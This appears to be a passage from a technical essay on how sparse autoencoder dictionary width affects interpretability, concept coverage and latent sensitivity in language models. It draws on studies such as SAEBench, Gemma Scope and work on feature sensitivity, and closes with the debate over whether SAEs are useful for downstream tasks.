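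Bricken and colleagues saw the same narrowing across the dictionaries they trained on a one-layer model, but they used human ratings of interpretability to compare latents from a dictionary of 4,096 with the model's neurons. Templeton and colleagues similarly compared 100 random latents from their narrowest SAE with 100 random neurons. The latents were much easier to interpret in both studies. This is a good reason to prefer latents to neurons, but neither comparison tested the effect of dictionary width.

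Narrower latents are only sometimes easier to explain. An absorbed latent for "starts with S, except in these forty words" is narrower than one for "starts with S" and much harder to describe. Some very common latents are also trivial to explain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) lists latents from a Gemma Scope SAE that respond to the word "often", to forms of "used" and to the articles "a" and "an". Explanations of these latents predicted their activations with F1 scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.94. In an SAE trained only on medical text, explanations scored 1.00 for a latent for infectious mononucleosis, 0.94 for one for taste sensations and 0.91 for one for the enzyme catalase. These are all selected examples.

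### SAEBench's results by width

The argument therefore cannot settle the matter without measurements. The best evidence that the average latent improves with width comes from SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues trained each of the seven designs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of Pythia-160M. To compare widths, they averaged each design's scores over the SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. They also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million latents, at three layers of Gemma 2 2B and three of Gemma 2 9B.

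| Measure | Seven designs, 4K to 65K | Gemma Scope, 16K to 1M |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better with width | Better with width |
| Automated interpretability | Generally better with width | Better with width |
| Absorption | Worse with width, only slightly for Matryoshka | Worse with width |
| Sparse probing | Little difference | Better at later layers |
| Spurious correlation removal | Worse for most designs, generally better for Matryoshka | Worse with width |

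Wider Gemma Scope SAEs get higher interpretability scores. *SAEBench* measured this after the SAEs were released, so it is the appropriate citation for the claim, rather than the original *Gemma Scope* report.

This result is hard to reconcile with Gemma Scope 2, where width had no significant effect on interpretability in Gemma 3 1B. The Matryoshka loss in Gemma Scope 2 probably doesn't explain the difference by itself, because SAEBench scores generally rose with width for every design, including Matryoshka. The difference could also come from the language model, the frequency penalty or noise. Noise is less likely to explain the SAEBench trend, because the trend appears in several designs and in a separate collection of SAEs.

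SAEBench trained every SAE in its comparison on the same 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 80, that is an average of about 10 million activations per latent in a dictionary of 4,096 and 600,000 in one of 65,536. If anything, this should put the wider SAEs at a disadvantage. In Gemma Scope, the narrowest SAEs had the least training data, which favors the wider ones.

The absorption scores come from a revised version of the first-letter test. For each token, the test measures how much of the "starts with S" direction comes from the SAE's main S latents and how much comes from other latents. If the main latents contribute 3 units and the others 1, the absorption score is 0.25. The older test missed this kind of partial absorption. With the published settings, any active latent that points even slightly towards the probe's direction counts as absorbing, so the score may include some accidental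 overlap. SAEs with the same L0 have the same number of active latents at any width, so this overlap seems unlikely to explain the whole trend.

Wider dictionaries do worse on spurious correlation removal, but this result deserves less weight because Chanin's audit found the test unreliable. Two other measures still conflict, because as dictionaries widen, explanations predict activations better but general latents miss more of the inputs they should cover.

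### Why rarer latents can score higher

Part of the rise in interpretability scores may come from the test. Karvonen and colleagues use detection scoring with 14 passages for each latent. Two are among those that activate the latent most strongly, two more are sampled from activating passages in proportion to activation strength, and ten are random.

A judge that rejects every passage gets ten of the 14 right and scores 0.71. Chanin's SAE with random weights scored about the same (0.694). The trained Gemma Scope SAE in the same audit scored 0.790, about one more correct passage per latent than rejecting everything. Small differences in score between widths therefore amount to less than one passage per latent.

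Rare latents have an advantage on the ten random passages. Suppose every explanation is too broad by the same factor, so that it fits twice as many passages as actually activate the latent, and the judge applies it faithfully:

| Passages that activate the latent | Passages that fit the explanation | Random passages wrongly accepted, out of 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.92 |
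| 1% | 2% | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.999 |

The three explanations are equally inaccurate, but the errors in the last row almost never show up because random text almost never mentions the subject. At a fixed L0, widening a dictionary makes its average latent fire less often, so the score can rise even if people would find the explanations no more accurate.

This accounts for an unknown share of the measured rise. In Gemma Scope 2, rare latents scored only slightly higher than frequent ones, so the effect may be small. A better test would replace the random passages with near misses. For a latent supposedly about Brexit, these could be passages about other referendums or about British politics before 2016. A judge could then score well only if the explanation correctly separated passages that activate the latent from similar ones that don't.

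### Which concepts get their own latent

The evidence for the other conclusion, that wider dictionaries have latents for more concepts, is much stronger. Templeton and colleagues tested it with lists of known concepts. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any of the explanations specifically identified the concept. An explanation that mentioned only mid-20th-century physicists would not count, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" would barely qualify.

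They looked for latents for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often its name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Often-mentioned elements almost always had one, and rarely mentioned elements usually did not. Wider SAEs had latents for rarer concepts, and how often a concept had to appear to have a latent was similar in all four categories.

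In these measurements, a concept has an even chance of getting a latent when its frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. That threshold is a little less than one mention per million tokens in the narrowest SAE, which has about 1 million live latents, and a little less than one per 12 million tokens in the widest, which has about 12 million. When frequency is rescaled by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincide. If the pattern continues to hold, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

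The rule depends on the number of live latents, not the nominal width. If only 7% of the widest SAE's latents had been dead, as in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, it would have had 31 million live latents instead of 12 million. By this rule, it could then have covered concepts more than two and a half times as rare.

Even the widest SAE was far from complete. It had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude could list them all and name dozens of streets in many of them. The reconstruction can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. As Templeton and colleagues note, one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. But someone searching the dictionary wouldn't find a latent for New York City itself.

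Splitting uses up some of the additional latents. From the narrowest SAE to the widest, the number of San Francisco latents grew about as fast as the number of live latents. If every latent had split at that rate, almost none would have been left for new concepts. New concepts did appear, so most latents must have split less. The researchers chose San Francisco to illustrate splitting, so it may be an extreme case.

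These tests are limited to four categories of concepts with unambiguous one-word names, which make their frequency easy to count. It is unclear how to count instances of flattery or evasiveness, or whether the same rule would apply to them. The SAEs also trained on nearly the same mixture of text as Claude, so the tests can't distinguish a concept that was too rare in the SAE's training data from one that Claude represents weakly. The tests also use only one prompt per concept, so a latent that responds to "The physicist Richard Feynman" might be inactive in many other passages about him.

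### Latents that miss similar texts

A latent's sensitivity is how reliably it activates on texts like those that define it. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias, and because a latent may represent something more specific than its examples suggest. In one basic check, they gave Claude the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and their Golden Gate Bridge latent was the most active latent in each language.

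Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to do this for thousands of latents:

1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the latent. Ten are among its strongest examples and five are sampled according to strength.
2. Ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts that share what these examples have in common.
3. Run the language model and the SAE on the new texts, and count how many activate the latent.

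A latent that activates on eight of the ten has a sensitivity of 0.8. GPT-4.1-mini isn't given a written explanation of the latent, so a poor explanation can't lower the score. In early experiments, adding an explanation made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the explanations were often too general.

The method could still fail if the generated texts didn't resemble the originals. To check this, human annotators rated 62 generated texts that had not activated an interpretable latent, mixed with controls. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of generated texts that did activate it.

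Tian and colleagues examined 2,061 latents from the 1-million-latent Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most had high sensitivity, meaning they activated on a large share of the new texts, and sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with automated interpretability. Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. Latents with good explanations therefore usually have good sensitivity, but there are clear exceptions.

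The two scores can differ because detection scoring rarely includes passages where a latent should activate but doesn't. Suppose a latent activates on the word "watermelon" except in recipes. The explanation "mentions of watermelon" would probably give the right answer for all 14 passages, because they are very unlikely to include a watermelon recipe. But if three of the ten newly written texts are recipes, the latent's sensitivity is only 0.7.

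Sensitivity can also miss this fault. None of the 15 examples is a recipe, so GPT-4.1-mini might not write one, and the latent would then score 1.0. The test only detects failures on texts similar to the examples, so a latent used to detect a whole concept will probably miss more than its sensitivity suggests.

### How sensitivity changes with width

Tian and colleagues then compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs at the same layer. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with 1 million. The share of similar texts that a latent misses roughly doubled, from about 7% to 14%. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had more sensitive latents. Both trends remained after the researchers reweighted the latents so that each SAE had the same distribution of activation frequencies.

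These averages leave out many latents. Tian and colleagues cut each example to ten tokens on either side of the activating token and kept only latents that still activated on at least 90% of the shortened examples. This removed 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of 1 million. The removed latents may depend on longer context or be unreliable for some other reason. They would probably do worse than the rest on short generated texts, so the full dictionaries may differ by more than the averages show. The trend held when the researchers changed the 90% cut-off.

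Narrow concepts may also be harder to imitate. Almost any new text about watermelons will activate a latent for watermelons in general, but text written to activate a latent for watermelon-eating contests will work only if GPT-4.1-mini identifies what the examples have in common. Some of the decline could therefore reflect mistakes by GPT-4.1-mini instead of gaps in the latents. The human ratings reduce this concern, but they don't compare widths. Reweighting by frequency should also help, because narrow concepts are mostly rare.

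For the SAEBench SAEs, Tian and colleagues report that sensitivity fell with width in all seven designs, at an L0 of about 80. Matryoshka SAEs followed the same pattern even though their absorption barely rises with width, which suggests that absorption isn't the only cause. This evidence is less clear than the evidence for Gemma Scope, because an appendix table on the filtering gives average sensitivities on Gemma 2 2B of 0.984 at 4,000 latents, 0.982 at 16,000, and 0.978 to 0.986 for the various designs at 65,000. If these are sensitivities, they hardly decline with width. But the column may be mislabelled, since one would expect values around 0.98 for the share of shortened examples that still activate a latent after a 90% cut-off.

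Still, the Gemma Scope result is a serious objection to the claim that the average latent improves with width. In the same family of SAEs, as width grows, explanations predict activations better but latents activate less reliably on similar text. Whether that makes the latents more or less interpretable depends on how they are used. For reading an SAE's output on a given text, it is enough that an explanation holds whenever its latent is active, but drawing conclusions from an inactive latent also requires high sensitivity.

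### Sweeps in other domains

In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) trained SAEs on models that outline tumours in brain scans, using expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32. They describe the latents at 8 as broader and less interpretable, and those at 32 as too fragmented, with a high share of dead latents, so they chose 16. They report reconstruction error, explained variance and dead latents for each setting but no interpretability score, so their judgment is only weak evidence that a dictionary can be too wide as well as too narrow.

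O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million latents on Gemma 2 9B activations from medical questions and answers. They raised the target L0 from 20 to about 650 as the dictionaries grew, so their results can't isolate the effect of width. Their main comparison is with Gemma Scope SAEs, which explained 15% to 20% less variance on the medical text.

That comparison suggests another way to cover rare concepts, which is to train the SAE on text where they are more common. If a disease appears once in 10 million tokens of general text but once in 100,000 tokens of medical text, the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet implies that covering it requires about 10 million live latents with general text and 100,000 with medical text. This assumes that the concept's frequency in the SAE's own training data sets the threshold, which nobody has shown directly. For a researcher interested in one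 subject, changing the data may take far less compute than widening the dictionary.

### Whether width helps in use

SAEs of different widths can also be compared on a practical task. The most relevant test in SAEBench is sparse probing, which uses 35 yes-or-no classification tasks from five datasets, including recognising the language of a document, the profession in a biography and the sentiment of a review. With one latent per task, every SAE beat the best single residual-stream dimension, which scored 0.65. But Karvonen and colleagues found that the SAEs' scores fell within a narrow range and differed little between widths.

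The extra latents may still be useful. French text, nurses and negative reviews are all common, so even a narrow dictionary probably has latents for them. Widening the dictionary mainly adds latents for rare concepts, and a benchmark built from large labelled datasets includes few of them. Sparse probing scores could therefore stay flat even if the wider dictionary covers many more concepts.

The more basic question is whether SAEs of any width beat simpler methods when labels are available. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods do better on several of their benchmark's tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with classifiers trained on the original activations, in settings that ought to favour a dictionary of clean concepts. Labelled examples were scarce, unevenly split between classes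 or partly wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. The SAE classifiers won on some datasets, but letting researchers choose them as well as the ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, reported a similar result in March 2025 in a post titled *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Classifiers that used SAE latents did worse than a linear probe on the activations, and the team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

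Peng, Movva and colleagues answered such findings later in 2025, in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They accept that SAEs are often a poor choice when one already knows the concept and can label examples of it. But they argue that SAEs are still valuable for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for, such as when searching a large set of texts for patterns that predict some outcome.

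The reply seems right about what the negative results cover, and it clarifies what width is useful for. A researcher can detect a known concept by training a probe on the activations, without a dictionary. To discover an unknown concept with a dictionary, the researcher needs it to already contain a latent for that concept, which is more likely when the dictionary is wide. Low sensitivity also does less harm in discovery, because a researcher can still notice a pattern from a latent that activates on only 60% of the relevant texts, then label examples and train a probe to find the rest.
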